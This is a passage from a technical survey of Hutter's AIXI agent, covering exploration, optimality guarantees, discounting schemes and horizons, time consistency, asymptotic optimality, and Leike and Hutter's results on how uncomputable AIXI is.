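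The lifetime needed to make R the better first action depends on the weights. If the first environment weighs n times as much as the second, the lifetime must exceed 1.5n steps. If the second environment's description is ten bits longer than the first's, n is 1,024 and the lifetime must exceed 1,536 steps. With a difference of twenty bits, it must exceed about 1.6 million. Each additional bit in the description of a promising environment doubles the lifetime needed to make testing for it worthwhile.

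Hutter makes a similar point with an agent that looks for the smallest value of an unknown function. The function has two inputs, 0 and 1, whose values are each 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability. The agent tries input 0 and gets 2. Input 1 has an expected value of 2.5, so an agent that only considers its next guess will stay with input 0 forever. An agent that minimizes the expected sum of the values from all its remaining guesses will try input 1 if it has at least four left. With exactly four, the expected sum is 7.75 if it tries input 1 and 8 if it stays with input 0. Hutter reports a proof that an agent with a mixture over functions tests every input if the number of inputs is finite and its horizon is long enough.

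### Predictions on and off the agent's path

A predictor doesn't face this problem because it sees the next symbol whatever it predicted. A wrong guess adds one error but is as informative as a right one. Hutter notes that an agent that knows the probabilities and receives a reward of 1 for each correct prediction doesn't need to look ahead. It maximises its total reward over any lifetime by always guessing the most likely next symbol.

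Solomonoff's convergence theorem also holds for AIXI, with a similar bound, for predictions of the next percept along the history that actually occurs. The actions don't affect the proof, and Hutter calls them "pure spectators". In 2000 he extended the result to predictions several steps ahead, but only up to a fixed number.

However, AIXI chooses an action by comparing it with others, and these results cover only the actions it takes. An agent that always plays L in the example above predicts every reward perfectly. It still assigns a probability of 1/3 to R giving a reward of 1, and experience with L can't change that. Hutter notes that AIXI's choices are only sure to approach those of an agent that knows μ if its predictions also converge for the actions it doesn't take. He reports that this happens for a bounded horizon in environments where the prediction errors for untried actions stay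 within a constant multiple of the errors for the action taken, but adds that some relevant environments don't have this property.

In one of Hutter's examples, only one of N actions gives a reward. Any policy has to try the actions in some order, so it may fail N − 1 times before it finds the right one. Specifying one of N actions takes about log₂ N bits, so a 20-bit environment can lead to more than a million errors. A Solomonoff predictor makes at most about 28 errors on a sequence that a 20-bit program prints. It makes fewer errors because each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining weight, while a wrong action may rule out just one candidate.

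In another of Hutter's examples, the agent has only two actions, and its first choice leads permanently to either "heaven", where every reward is 1, or "hell", where every reward is 0. In a second environment the two actions are swapped. However much computing power it has, the agent can't find out which environment it is in before it chooses, and for either choice there is an environment in which it never receives any reward.

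### Games against a fixed opponent

Hutter treats games such as chess as a special case of this scheme, with the opponent as part of the environment. The agent's actions are its moves, and its observations are the opponent's replies. The reward is 0 until the end of the game, when the agent receives 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Every game lasts n rounds, with dummy moves added if play ends early. The game belongs to AIXI's class of environments if a program can simulate the opponent, as it can for one that plays by minimax.

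An agent that knows the rules and knows that its opponent plays minimax only needs to run expectimax to the end of the game, and Hutter shows that it then plays minimax too. An agent that considered only the next reward would play chess badly, since almost every move earns an immediate reward of 0.

If an agent knows its opponent and plays an endless series of independent games, each at most n steps long, it only has to plan to the end of the current game. Any horizon of at least n steps leads to the same moves.

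AIXI has to learn the rules and the opponent's habits from observations and rewards. This takes a series of games, because each game gives a reward only at its end. Hutter describes how the learning might go. At first AIXI makes many illegal moves, which lose the game at once, so it quickly learns which moves are legal. It then learns to recognise lost positions and the positions that lead to them, and tries to delay its defeats. Hutter remarks that avoiding checkmate for 20, 30 or 40 moves against a master would already be an achievement. Eventually AIXI wins a game by luck, or guesses that checkmating the opponent brings a reward, and from then on it plays minimax and beats every grandmaster.

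AIXI may also do better than minimax, which assumes a perfect opponent, because AIXI can learn that its opponent always falls for the same trap and keep setting it.

Hutter calls this account informal and doesn't prove how many games AIXI would need. If the number is unrealistic, he suggests rewarding good moves during the game or starting with simpler games.

A horizon that ends with the current game may also be too short for an agent that is still learning. Even if the games are independent, what AIXI learns in one can help it in the next. With a horizon of one game, it has no reason to risk a loss to test an unfamiliar opening, just as the short-lived agent had no reason to try R.

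### What Hutter proved

AIXI is by definition the policy that maximises expected reward under the universal mixture, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls this the precise sense in which it is optimal. AIXI does best on average over all computable environments, weighted by the prior, but not in every one.

In *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, Hutter (2000) said there were strong arguments that the agent behaves optimally in any computable environment. By 2003, he presented universal optimality only as something he expected to be true. The example of heaven and hell shows that no agent can be universally optimal in the most literal sense.

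Hutter did prove two weaker properties, which *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* states for mixtures over any countable class of environments. The first is Pareto optimality, which means that no other policy does at least as well as the best policy for the mixture in every environment of the class and better in at least one. The proof uses the fact that a policy's value in the mixture is the weighted average of its values in the individual environments, with all weights positive. If another policy did that well, its average would be higher than that of the best policy for the mixture, which is impossible.

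Pareto optimality is a weak guarantee of a policy's quality. In the two-environment example with a lifetime of 4, trying R first is Pareto optimal, but so is always playing L, because no other policy earns as much in the first environment. Hutter regards the property as a minimum requirement and proves a stronger version, balanced Pareto optimality. If another policy does better than the mixture's best policy in some environments, it must lose at least as much in others, once the gains and losses are multiplied by the environments' weights. For example, always playing L instead of trying R gains 0.6 in the first environment and loses 1.6 in the second, which after weighting is a gain of 0.4 and a loss of 0.53.

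The other property is self-optimisation. A policy is self-optimising for a class of environments if, in every one of them, its average reward per step approaches that of an agent that knows the environment from the start. Hutter proves that if any policy is self-optimising for a class, the best policy for the mixture over that class is too.

The argument also applies to the two-environment example. Compared with an informed agent, a policy that tries R once and then plays the better action loses 0.6 in the first environment and nothing in the second. Its weighted loss is 2/3 × 0.6 = 0.4 for any lifetime, and the best policy for the mixture can't have a larger one. The best policy therefore loses at most 0.4 ÷ (2/3) = 0.6 in the first environment and 0.4 ÷ (1/3) = 1.2 in the second. An agent with a lifetime of 3 that breaks the tie in favour of L loses exactly 1.2 in the second environment.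 Over a million steps, a loss of 1.2 hardly affects the average.

Hutter applies the theorem to ergodic Markov decision processes, in which some policy visits every state again and again, so no mistake is permanent. He constructs a self-optimising policy that acts at random for about m^(2/3) of its m steps, or about 10,000 steps in a lifetime of a million. It estimates the probabilities and then follows the best plan for those estimates. If the class is finite, the average loss of the policy that is best for the mixture shrinks at least as fast as m^(−1/3), so a lifetime a thousand times longer cuts the bound on this loss to a tenth.

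This result compares different agents, one for each lifetime. For a single agent that runs forever, Hutter uses discounting and requires the effective horizon to grow without limit, as it does when the reward at step t has weight 1/t². Geometric discounting doesn't meet this condition. In the example, an agent with a discount factor of 0.6 values trying R at 0.57 and always playing L at 0.6. It makes the same comparison at every step, so it plays L forever, even if R would give a reward of 1 each time.

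The self-optimisation theorem doesn't apply to AIXI's own class of environments, because that class contains both versions of heaven and hell and no policy is self-optimising for all of it. Hutter lists classes for which the theorem holds, such as repeated games and prediction problems, but each result concerns a separate agent whose mixture contains only the environments in that class.

For AIXI itself, Hutter proposed a more lenient criterion, which counts wrong decisions instead of lost rewards. A decision is wrong if it differs from what an informed agent would do after the same history. Choosing hell then counts as one mistake, however long the agent stays there. Hutter claimed that with a growing horizon, the share of wrong decisions falls to zero in every environment "of relevance", but he had no proof and didn't define relevance. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*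 (2025) notes that objective guarantees of optimality or convergence are still difficult to prove for universal agents. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that some choices of the prior weights prevent AIXI from ever converging to optimal behaviour.

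## Choosing how far ahead to look, 2000 to 2014

AIXI's formula doesn't specify the lifetime m. In 2000, Hutter called the choice of this horizon the only significant arbitrariness in the model. He thought any sufficiently large number with a short description might do, such as 2^65,536 steps, but that the choice might also turn out to be a central problem for universal agents. He expected a long enough horizon to remove most or all of the difficulty of balancing exploration against using what the agent already knows, but later results went against this.

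### No natural lifetime

A fixed lifetime requires a value for m, which is usually unknown. In *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, Hutter (2006) points out that people often decide how long to run a system by watching how well it performs. One could try to avoid choosing m by letting it grow without limit and using the policy to which the best policies for each m converge.

Hutter says that immortal agents are lazy, and gives an example in which extending the lifetime without limit fails. The agent can claim a single reward at any step, and the reward is 1 − 1/k if it claims at step k. The best policy waits until the last step, so it gets 0.9 with a lifetime of 10 steps and 0.999 with a lifetime of 1,000. As the lifetime grows, the agent claims later and later. In the limit, it never claims and gets 0, although almost 1 was available.

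Without a last step or discounting, this game has no best policy. Claiming at step k is always worse than claiming at step k + 1, and never claiming is worst of all. The long-run average gives every policy a score of 0, so it can't distinguish between them.

### Ways of weighting the future

The main alternatives differ in how they weight later rewards. The table compares them by their half-value horizon, which is the effective horizon for a tolerance of one half.

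| Scheme | Weight of step t for an agent at step k | Half-value horizon at step k |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime m | 1 up to step m, then 0 | (m − k + 1)/2 |
| Moving window of H steps | 1 for the next H steps, then 0 | H/2 |
| Geometric | γ^t | ln 2 / ln(1/γ), or 69 steps for γ = 0.99 |
| Quadratic | 1/(t(t + 1)) | k |
| Near-harmonic | 1/(t ln² t) | about k² |
| Universal | 2^(−K(t)) | no computable bound |

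In 2000, Hutter wrote that geometric discounting was "no real solution" because it only replaced the arbitrary lifetime with an arbitrary effective horizon. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which proposes a single measure of machine intelligence, makes the same objection. An agent with a discount factor of 0.95 won't plan more than about 20 steps ahead. For every horizon, there is a task that needs a longer one. Hutter's example is that a horizon of five moves is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

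Quadratic discounting avoids a fixed time scale. The weights from step k onwards add up to 1/k, and those from step 2k onwards to 1/(2k), so at step k half of the remaining weight lies in the next k steps. An agent looks about 100 steps ahead at step 100 and about 1,000 steps ahead at step 1,000. Hutter recommends this scheme and compares it to people, who at the age of k years usually don't plan for more than the next k years.

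The drawback is that the search has to get deeper over time. To cover 99% of the remaining weight, a planner at step k has to look 99k steps ahead. With two actions and two percepts, the search tree has about 10^596 leaves at step 10 and 10^5960 at step 100. With a geometric discount factor of 0.99, the depth stays at 459 steps. In both cases, though, a program can calculate the required depth.

This is not true of the universal discount, which Hutter also considered. It gives step t the weight 2^(−K(t)), where K(t) is the Kolmogorov complexity of t. Some enormous numbers, such as 2^65,536, have far shorter programs than most numbers of similar size, so the corresponding steps get far more weight than most of their neighbours.

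No computable function can bound the resulting horizon. Suppose a program f could calculate, for every step k, a later step by which at least half of the remaining weight has gone. Applying f 100 times, starting from step 1, would lead to a step with at most 2^(−100) of the total weight at or after it. But the code for f and the number 100 are enough to describe that step. If this description takes 64 bits, the step alone has a weight of at least 2^(−64), which is a contradiction. If the code for f is longer, more repetitions give the same contradiction, because each one halves the permitted weight, while describing the number of repetitions takes only a few extra bits.

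The discount alone then makes planning uncomputable, even in a trivial game. Suppose an agent at step k can choose between a reward of 1/2 per step for ever and a reward of 1 per step for the next T steps, followed by nothing. It knows k and T. The second offer is better if more than half of the remaining weight lies in those T steps. If some program chose correctly for every k and T, one could try T = 1, 2, 3 and so on until the program took the second offer, which would give a computable bound on the horizon. Allowing the program a loss of 0.1 doesn't change the conclusion, since the argument works for any fixed fraction of the weight.

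*Universal Intelligence* suggests dropping the discount and allowing only environments whose total reward is finite. The environment then determines how much early and late rewards are worth. This removes the arbitrary parameter, but the agent no longer has a known point after which it can ignore rewards. If it can take 1/2 at once or wait for a single reward of 1 when a given program halts, the right choice depends on whether the program halts, which is undecidable in general, as in the halting game.

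### Plans that change with age

A moving window keeps the search tree a constant size. Chess programs do something similar when they search a fixed number of moves ahead and estimate the value of the final positions. But because the window moves with the agent, the agent may not follow its own earlier plan when the time comes.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, show that this can leave an agent with no reward at all, using a game much like the one with the lazy agent. The agent can claim a single reward, which is 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3 and so on. Its window covers the current step and the next. At step 1 it can have 1/2 now or 2/3 at step 2, so it plans to claim at step 2. At step 2 its window also covers step 3, where the reward is 3/4, so it waits again. It makes the same decision at every step and never claims the reward.

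An agent with geometric discounting does eventually claim a reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, the reward at step 3 has the highest discounted value, so the agent waits until then and takes 3/4. With a factor of 0.999, it waits until step 31. In both cases, it still prefers its original plan when it reaches the chosen step.

People change their plans in a similar way. Lattimore and Hutter cite the finding that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later would rather have $100 at once than $110 the next day. Hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward by one plus a multiple of the delay, reproduces this. If the multiple is 1 per day, the $110 is at first worth 110/32 = 3.44 and the $100 is worth 100/31 = 3.23. Thirty days later they are worth 110/2 = 55 and 100, so the preference reverses.

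Lattimore and Hutter give an exact condition for avoiding such reversals. They let an agent use a different list of weights at every age and call the scheme time consistent if, in every environment, the agent's later choices agree with its earlier plans. A scheme is time consistent exactly when the weights at each age are proportional to the original weights for all remaining steps. The theorem assumes finitely many actions and observations, rewards between 0 and 1, and expected future rewards whose weighted value shrinks to zero with time. The last assumption holds if the weights have a finite sum.

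One half of the proof is easy, because multiplying all weights by the same number doesn't change which policy is best. For the other half, suppose the ratio between two weights changes. For example, step 10 might weigh twice as much as step 11 at age 1, but three times as much at age 10. If the agent can have a reward of 0.4 at step 10 or 1 at step 11, at age 1 it compares 0.8 with 1 and plans to wait, but at age 10 it compares 1.2 with 1 and takes the smaller reward. For any change in the ratio, some pair of rewards will make the agent reverse its plan.

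A fixed lifetime meets the condition, and so does quadratic discounting if each step keeps its weight as the agent gets older. A moving window doesn't, because in the example steps 2 and 3 have weights 1 and 0 when seen from step 1, but both have weight 1 when seen from step 2. If the weights depend only on the delay, geometric discounting is the only time-consistent scheme, as the economist Robert Strotz found in 1955 in a different setting. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) uses a fixed lifetime for time consistency and cites a 2014 version of Lattimore and Hutter's work.

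Small departures from the condition cause little loss. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent's loss, measured by its original weights, is at most about the sum of the changes in its weights over time. The bound applies to rounding errors and to planners that cut off geometric weights at a constant depth. For a discount factor of 0.99 and a depth of 459 steps, it is about 2% of the total weight. They add that serious inconsistency seems rare in game-playing programs, presumably because few strategic games keep offering a slightly better reward for waiting.

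An agent that knows its weights will change can treat its future selves as other players in a game. Lattimore and Hutter prove that this game always has a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is a policy under which no single self gains by deviating, whatever has happened before. The example with the two-step window has two such equilibria. In one, the agent would claim at every even step, so it waits at step 1 and then gets 2/3. In the other, it would claim at every odd step, so it takes 1/2 immediately. The theory doesn't determine which equilibrium the agent should follow, and Lattimore and Hutter consider this another reason to use time-consistent weights.

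### Discounted and average reward

Using the long-run average reward avoids a choice of discount weights. Hutter's 2006 paper compares this average with discounting for an arbitrary sequence of rewards between 0 and 1. It considers the limit of the average reward up to step m, as m grows, and the limit of the discounted value of all rewards from step k onwards, as k grows. If the weights never increase and have a finite sum, and both limits exist, then the limits are equal. This result holds without any assumption about the environment.

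However, either limit can fail to exist. If the rewards alternate between 1 and 0, the average tends to 1/2, but under geometric discounting with a factor of 0.9, the value is about 0.53 whenever the next reward is 1 and about 0.47 whenever it is 0. If the ones and zeros come in runs of length 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, the average still tends to 1/2, but the geometrically discounted value swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1, because the runs eventually become much longer than the horizon. Quadratic discounting gives a limit of 1/2 here because its horizon grows faster than the runs.

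If the runs double in length each time, even the average keeps swinging between 1/3 and 2/3. The value under the near-harmonic discount, whose horizon grows roughly with the square of the agent's age, still converges to 1/2.

Hutter proves the general pattern behind these examples. If the horizon grows at least in proportion to age, convergence of the average implies convergence of the discounted value. If it grows at most in proportion to age, convergence of the discounted value implies convergence of the average. To prove the first statement, he rewrites the discounted value at step k as a weighted combination of averages up to later steps, with a correction for the rewards before step k. This correction stays bounded only if the horizon is long enough. Quadratic discounting satisfies both conditions, so the average converges exactly when the discounted value does.

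These theorems describe what the two measures converge to once the agent has received its rewards. They don't help an agent calculate a long-run average in advance, so the halting game remains undecidable.

### Strong and weak asymptotic optimality

An agent that has to learn can't act perfectly from the start, but one might expect it to eventually. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define two versions of this goal. Both use the gap, at each step, between the best value any policy could achieve from the current history and the value of the agent's own policy. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if this gap shrinks to zero in every environment of the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap's average over all steps so far shrinks to zero, which allows the agent to keep making serious mistakes forever as long as they become rare.

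Neither version penalises irreversible mistakes, because both start from the history the agent has produced. An agent that has chosen hell has a gap of zero from then on, since no policy can do better there. Even so, both goals are hard to reach in the class of all deterministic computable environments.

Lattimore and Hutter first prove that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if a program can calculate the discount weights. The proof starts with an environment in which pressing "up" always gives a reward of 0.5 and pressing "down" gives 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the next 29 steps account for just over a quarter of the remaining weight. An agent about to press "down" 29 times in a row therefore has a value below 0.375, while the best possible value is 0.5. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent can do this only finitely many times.

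A second environment behaves the same way until the agent makes its last such run. After that, 29 consecutive presses of "down" unlock a reward of 1 for every further press of "down". The agent can't tell the two environments apart without making another such run, so it never finds the reward. Its value stays at or below 1/2, while pressing "down" from then on would be worth about 3/4.

This argument requires the agent to follow a fixed rule, so that there is a definite last run. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents a randomised agent that achieves the strong goal in all computable environments if its horizon is bounded. Such an agent can keep exploring for ever, with a probability that shrinks towards zero. The paper tentatively conjectures that no agent with an unbounded horizon can do the same, because its horizon may grow faster than it can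 learn about long-term effects.

Lattimore and Hutter also show that no computable deterministic policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal, whatever the discount. The environment can contain a copy of the policy and give a reward of 1 only when the agent does something else, so the agent always gets 0 even though 1 is available at every step. They note that such an environment is roughly as complex as the policy itself, and that the world doesn't usually seem to be adversarial like this. But if the environment is another learning agent, the two could each keep growing more complex to outdo the other.

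Their third result depends on the horizon. With quadratic weights, no policy is weakly asymptotically optimal, computable or not. With these weights, an agent at step t has a horizon of about t steps, and it may have to test an action for that long to rule out a reward that would matter to it. Suppose "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 1/4. If the agent presses "down" from step t to step 2t, its average gap over the first 2t steps is at least 1/64. A weakly asymptotically optimal agent can't do this infinitely often, because its average gap must shrink to zero. But after it has made its last such run, a second environment can reward one more run with 1 at every step afterwards. The agent's value there is at most 1/2, whereas pressing "down" throughout is worth at least 5/8.

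With geometric discounting the horizon stays constant, and weak asymptotic optimality becomes possible. Lattimore and Hutter construct a policy that acts optimally for the first environment that fits the history, in a list of all deterministic computable environments. At step t, with probability 1/t, the policy starts a burst of random actions that lasts log t steps. Exploration takes up about a hundred of the first million steps, and the fraction of steps spent exploring tends to zero.

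The policy can change its preferred environment only finitely often, since the true one is on the list and always fits. Suppose it settled on a wrong environment and kept losing reward as a result. Infinitely many bursts would then start when a better plan existed, and by chance one of them would follow that plan for a whole horizon. The percepts would contradict the wrong environment, and the policy would drop it. So with probability 1, the policy doesn't keep losing reward by settling on a wrong environment.

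The guarantee doesn't limit how long this takes. With two actions and a horizon of 459 steps, a burst follows the right plan with a probability of less than 10^(−138). With natural logarithms, the bursts don't reach that length until about step 10^199. The policy is also uncomputable, because no program can list all the computable environments and no others. Lattimore and Hutter expect the guarantee to hold for horizons that grow no faster than the logarithm of age, and the impossibility result to hold for horizons that grow in proportion to age.

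Hutter's earlier theorem on self-optimising policies required a growing horizon, whereas these results support a constant one. The two are compatible because they apply to different classes of environments. The earlier theorem covered classes such as ergodic Markov decision processes, where a patient agent has good reason to explore and no mistake is permanent. In the class of all computable environments, a reward may depend on an arbitrarily long sequence of actions, so a longer horizon makes more distant rewards count and the agent has to spend more of its life testing for them.

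### Why AIXI stops exploring

Hutter had conjectured that AIXI itself was weakly asymptotically optimal for all computable environments, including random ones. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010. According to Lattimore and Hutter, his result covers every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior, meaning one that maximises expected reward under a single mixture of environments. They say his main idea was to show that AIXI eventually stops exploring. A Bayesian agent tries an unfamiliar action only if it expects to gain more reward than it loses by doing so. In some environments, after some histories, the agent gives too little weight to the environments that would reward trying the action, and nothing that happens afterwards raises that weight.

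The agent with a discount factor of 0.6 that never tries R is a small example of the effect. In the environment where R always gives a reward of 1, its gap is 0.4 at every step, so it isn't even weakly asymptotically optimal.

Orseau (2013) returned to the problem in *Asymptotic Non-Learnability of Universal Agents with Computable Horizon Functions*, which covers AIXI-type agents whose horizon a program can calculate. He proved that AIXI can be suboptimal in a certain sense, but argued that its behaviour is still the most rational. Both claims can hold because they use different standards. Given its prior, AIXI is right not to give up reward for a test that will probably fail, even if the test would have succeeded in the true environment.

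A computable horizon matters in Lattimore and Hutter's proof because their second environment has to calculate how many presses of "down" unlock the reward, and this number depends on the agent's horizon. If no program can calculate the horizon, the environment may fall outside the class. They think some uncomputable discounts probably allow strong asymptotic optimality, but expect these discounts to be unrealistic.

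Lattimore and Hutter believed that AIXI would become weakly asymptotically optimal if it explored in bursts, as their own policy does. Leike and Hutter later described a weakly asymptotically optimal agent that takes its extra exploration from agents that seek information instead of reward. None of these additions can raise expected reward by AIXI's own standard, because AIXI already maximises it.

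## How uncomputable AIXI is: the results of 2015 to 2018

AIXI's original formula has a fixed lifetime, which discounting replaces with an endless future. In 2015, Leike and Hutter examined whether this change makes AIXI harder to compute. They wanted a limit-computable version, for which a program can name an action for any history, revise it finitely many times and end with the right one.

Their results depend on how one defines value. Recursive value counts every reward the agent receives, multiplied by its discount weight and its probability. Iterative value, Hutter's definition for an endless future, counts only futures that never end and leads to higher bounds. The table shows the bounds for recursive value.

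| Agent | Horizon | Exactly optimal | Optimal up to ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows its computable environment | Fixed lifetime | Δ⁰₂ | Δ⁰₁ |
| Knows its computable environment | Endless, discounted | Δ⁰₂ | Δ⁰₁ |
| AIXI | Fixed lifetime | Δ⁰₃, Σ⁰₁-hard | Δ⁰₂, Σ⁰₁-hard |
| AIXI | Endless, discounted | Δ⁰₃, Σ⁰₁-hard | Δ⁰₂, Σ⁰₁-hard |

The Δ entries are upper bounds. Δ⁰₁ means computable, Δ⁰₂ means limit computable, and Δ⁰₃ means limit computable by a machine with a halting oracle. "Σ⁰₁-hard" is a lower bound, meaning that a program with access to the agent's policy could solve the halting problem. Leike and Hutter prove this lower bound only for some universal machines, but they prove that exact AIXI is uncomputable for every universal machine.

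The entries for a fixed lifetime refer to a single program that has to work for every lifetime m. For any one m, the best policy is a finite table of actions, and some program contains that table, even if nobody can tell which.

In both columns, the horizon makes no difference to the bounds.

### Why an endless future doesn't make values harder to approximate

At step t, the best achievable value after a given history is

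lim(m→∞) max(aₜ) Σ(eₜ) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [γₜrₜ ξ(e₁…eₜ) + … + γₘrₘ ξ(e₁…eₘ)] / [Γₜ ξ(e₁…eₜ₋₁)],

where ξ(e₁…eₖ) is short for the universal mixture's probability of the first k percepts, given the first k actions. The numerator adds up the weighted rewards of all possible futures. The denominator is the probability of the history so far, multiplied by the remaining discount weight.

For a fixed m, a program can approximate the numerator from below because it can approximate the mixture's probabilities from below, and adding, multiplying or taking the maximum of non-negative rising estimates gives estimates that also rise. For an endless future, the program also has to increase m, which can only raise the numerator because rewards are never negative. The program can therefore increase m and refine its probabilities at the same time, and its estimates still only rise.

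The arithmetical hierarchy expresses the same point with quantifiers. For a fixed m, the numerator exceeds a number q if there exists a computing time k after which the estimate exceeds q. For an endless future, there must exist a depth m and a computing time k with this property. The hierarchy treats adjacent "there exists" quantifiers as one block, so the numerator stays at Σ⁰₁.

The estimates of the denominator rise too, so the estimated value can move in either direction, as can the estimate of the Solomonoff prior's probability for the next symbol. The estimated value converges because the denominator isn't zero, which makes the value limit computable. None of this depends on the horizon, since the estimated value can move both ways even when the agent has only one step left.

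The argument depends on the numerator never falling as m grows. This can fail for knowledge-seeking agents, which maximise information instead of reward, because the measures of information can decrease as the horizon gets longer. Leike and Hutter show in their 2018 journal article that such an agent has a limit computable, near-optimal policy if its horizon is finite. Because of the possible decrease, their upper bound for an endless discounted future is one level higher, at Δ⁰₃, but they don't prove that the higher level is necessary.

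With finite horizons, an agent can be both limit computable and weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including random ones. One such agent normally follows a near-optimal policy for the universal mixture, but explores for a whole effective horizon when the information it could gain exceeds a threshold. The threshold has to fall towards zero, but slowly enough that the agent spends a vanishing share of its time exploring. With geometric discounting, a threshold of 1/√t at step t meets Leike and Hutter's condition.

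### Exact ties

To act, the agent has to find the action with the highest value. Suppose two actions are worth exactly 0.6 each. A program's estimates for them might be 0.61 and 0.59, then 0.599 and 0.601, then 0.6001 and 0.5999. Both estimates converge, but the action with the higher estimate can keep changing forever. A rule for ties, such as alphabetical order, doesn't help because the program can't determine whether the values are equal.

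A machine with a halting oracle can calculate any limit computable value to any requested precision. To choose between two actions, it starts with the one that the tie-breaking rule selects and switches if it finds that the other has a higher value. Increasingly precise calculations will eventually reveal any difference between the values. If the values are equal, the machine keeps its first answer, although the calculations never establish that this answer is final. Exact AIXI is therefore limit computable for a machine with a halting oracle, which puts it at Δ⁰₃ or below.

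If the environment is computable and the agent knows it, an ordinary program can calculate the values to any precision. The same procedure then works without an oracle, and the exact policy is at Δ⁰₂ or below. In both cases, the possibility of ties between actions raises the upper bound by one level.

Ties can cause this difficulty even if the agent doesn't plan ahead. In a toy example, an agent lives for one step and knows two programs, p and q. Button A gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 + 2^(−n−1) if p halts after n steps, and with probability 1/2 if p never halts. Button B depends on q in the same way. A program can calculate these probabilities to any precision, since running p for k steps gives A's probability with an error below 2^(−k−1). The better button is the one whose program halts first. This is the race game in a single step, and no program can always find the better button.

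### Accepting a small loss

An agent that accepts a small loss doesn't have to detect ties. The program can keep its current action until another action's estimated value is higher by, say, 0.005. Once all estimates are within 0.001 of the true values, each further switch improves the true value by at least 0.003, so the program can switch only finitely many times. The action it settles on is at most 0.007 worse than the best one. Leike and Hutter achieve the same effect by rounding the values to a grid. Since the values are limit computable, the choice of a nearly best action is limit computable too.

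Allowing the same loss at every decision isn't enough, however, because small losses add up. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 can earn either 0.9 or 0.6 at each step. Taking 0.6 once lowers its value by only 0.003, since the current step carries 1% of the remaining weight. An agent that tolerates a loss of 0.01 per decision could take 0.6 every time, which would give it a value of 0.6 instead of 0.9.

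Leike and Hutter's proof uses a fixed tolerance for each decision and doesn't account for this accumulation, but a small change fixes this. The agent can allow a loss of ε/2 at step 1, ε/4 at step 2, ε/8 at step 3 and so on, which keeps the total within ε. Leike and Hutter note that the tolerance may shrink at any computable rate without affecting the bounds.

### Why knowing the environment makes near-optimal play computable

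If we allow a small loss, AIXI becomes limit computable, while an agent that knows its environment becomes computable. They differ because a program can compute the second agent's probabilities to a known accuracy, but not AIXI's.

If an environment never ends, the probabilities of the possible next percepts add up to 1. Suppose there are three possible percepts, and a program's rising estimates of their probabilities have reached 0.5, 0.3 and 0.19. The estimates add up to 0.99, so none can rise by more than 0.01. The program can keep running until this margin of error is as small as needed.

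It can then cut off the future at the effective horizon for a tolerance of ε/2, which leaves ε/2 for calculation errors. With a discount factor of 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this requires a tree 528 steps deep.

A program for AIXI could cut off the tree at the same depth. But the universal mixture's probabilities add up to less than 1, because some of its environments may end. If the estimates for the three percepts add up to 0.9, the missing 0.1 may be the probability that no percept follows, or the program may not have run for long enough. In general, the program can't determine which, so a tree of known, finite depth doesn't make AIXI computable.

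Cutting off the future also requires discount weights that a program can calculate. The universal discount doesn't qualify, since no program can bound its horizon. Under this discount, near-optimal play for an agent that knows its environment is limit computable rather than computable. The discount doesn't raise the bounds for AIXI, because Leike and Hutter's proof only requires weights that a program can approximate from below.

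### An environment that punishes any computable AIXI

Leike and Hutter prove by contradiction that exact AIXI is uncomputable. Suppose a program could compute AIXI's action after every history. Then one could construct an environment that runs this program at every step and gives reward 0 as long as the agent takes the action the program computes. Once the agent takes any other action, the reward is 1 forever. This environment is computable, so it belongs to AIXI's class of environments and has some positive weight w.

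If AIXI acts in this environment, it gets 0 at every step because it follows its own policy. Its predictions converge along its own path, so the value it assigns to this policy tends to zero and eventually falls below w. The value of deviating stays at least w. This is because the environment gives probability 1 to everything that has happened, so its share of the remaining weight is at least w, and deviating in it is worth 1.

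If w is 0.001, for example, AIXI will at some point assign a value below 0.001 to its own policy and at least 0.001 to deviating. AIXI's policy would then not be optimal under its own mixture, which contradicts its definition. The argument holds for every universal machine.

For fixed lifetimes, the 2015 paper adds only that the lifetime must be long enough. But changing the lifetime can change the policy, and therefore the environment. Considering only the last decision of each lifetime avoids this complication. A program that could compute AIXI for every lifetime could also find the action with the highest expected next reward after any history. An environment that gives reward 0 for this action and 1 for any other leads to the same contradiction, so AIXI is uncomputable even if it only has to choose its last action.

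The proof doesn't extend to near-optimal policies, because the gain from deviating may be as small as w. If the environment takes 100 bits to describe, w is about 10^(−30), and an agent that tolerates a loss of 0.01 can ignore a gain that small.

### A universal machine with the halting problem built in

To get a lower bound for near-optimal policies, Leike and Hutter design a universal machine. From an ordinary universal mixture ξ, they construct an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as every observation is 1. When the first 0 appears, after n ones, the agent has to choose between two actions. Action α gives a reward of 1/2 at every later step. Action β gives a reward of 1 at every later step if program number n halts. If program n runs forever, ν produces nothing more after β, and the agent gets no further reward.

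A program can approximate ν's probabilities from below without solving the halting problem. Its estimate of the probability of a reward of 1 after β starts at 0 and rises if program n halts. AIXI's class therefore contains ν. A computable environment that never ends couldn't work like this, because it would have to produce a percept immediately after β, perhaps long before program n halts.

Leike and Hutter then define a new mixture,

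ξ′ = ½ν + ⅛ξ.

This is also a universal mixture, because it contains every environment in ξ with at least an eighth of its former weight. As long as ν behaves like ξ, percepts don't change the ratio of their weights. The ratio is therefore still 4 to 1 when the agent has to choose, so ν has 4/5 of the total weight and ξ has 1/5.

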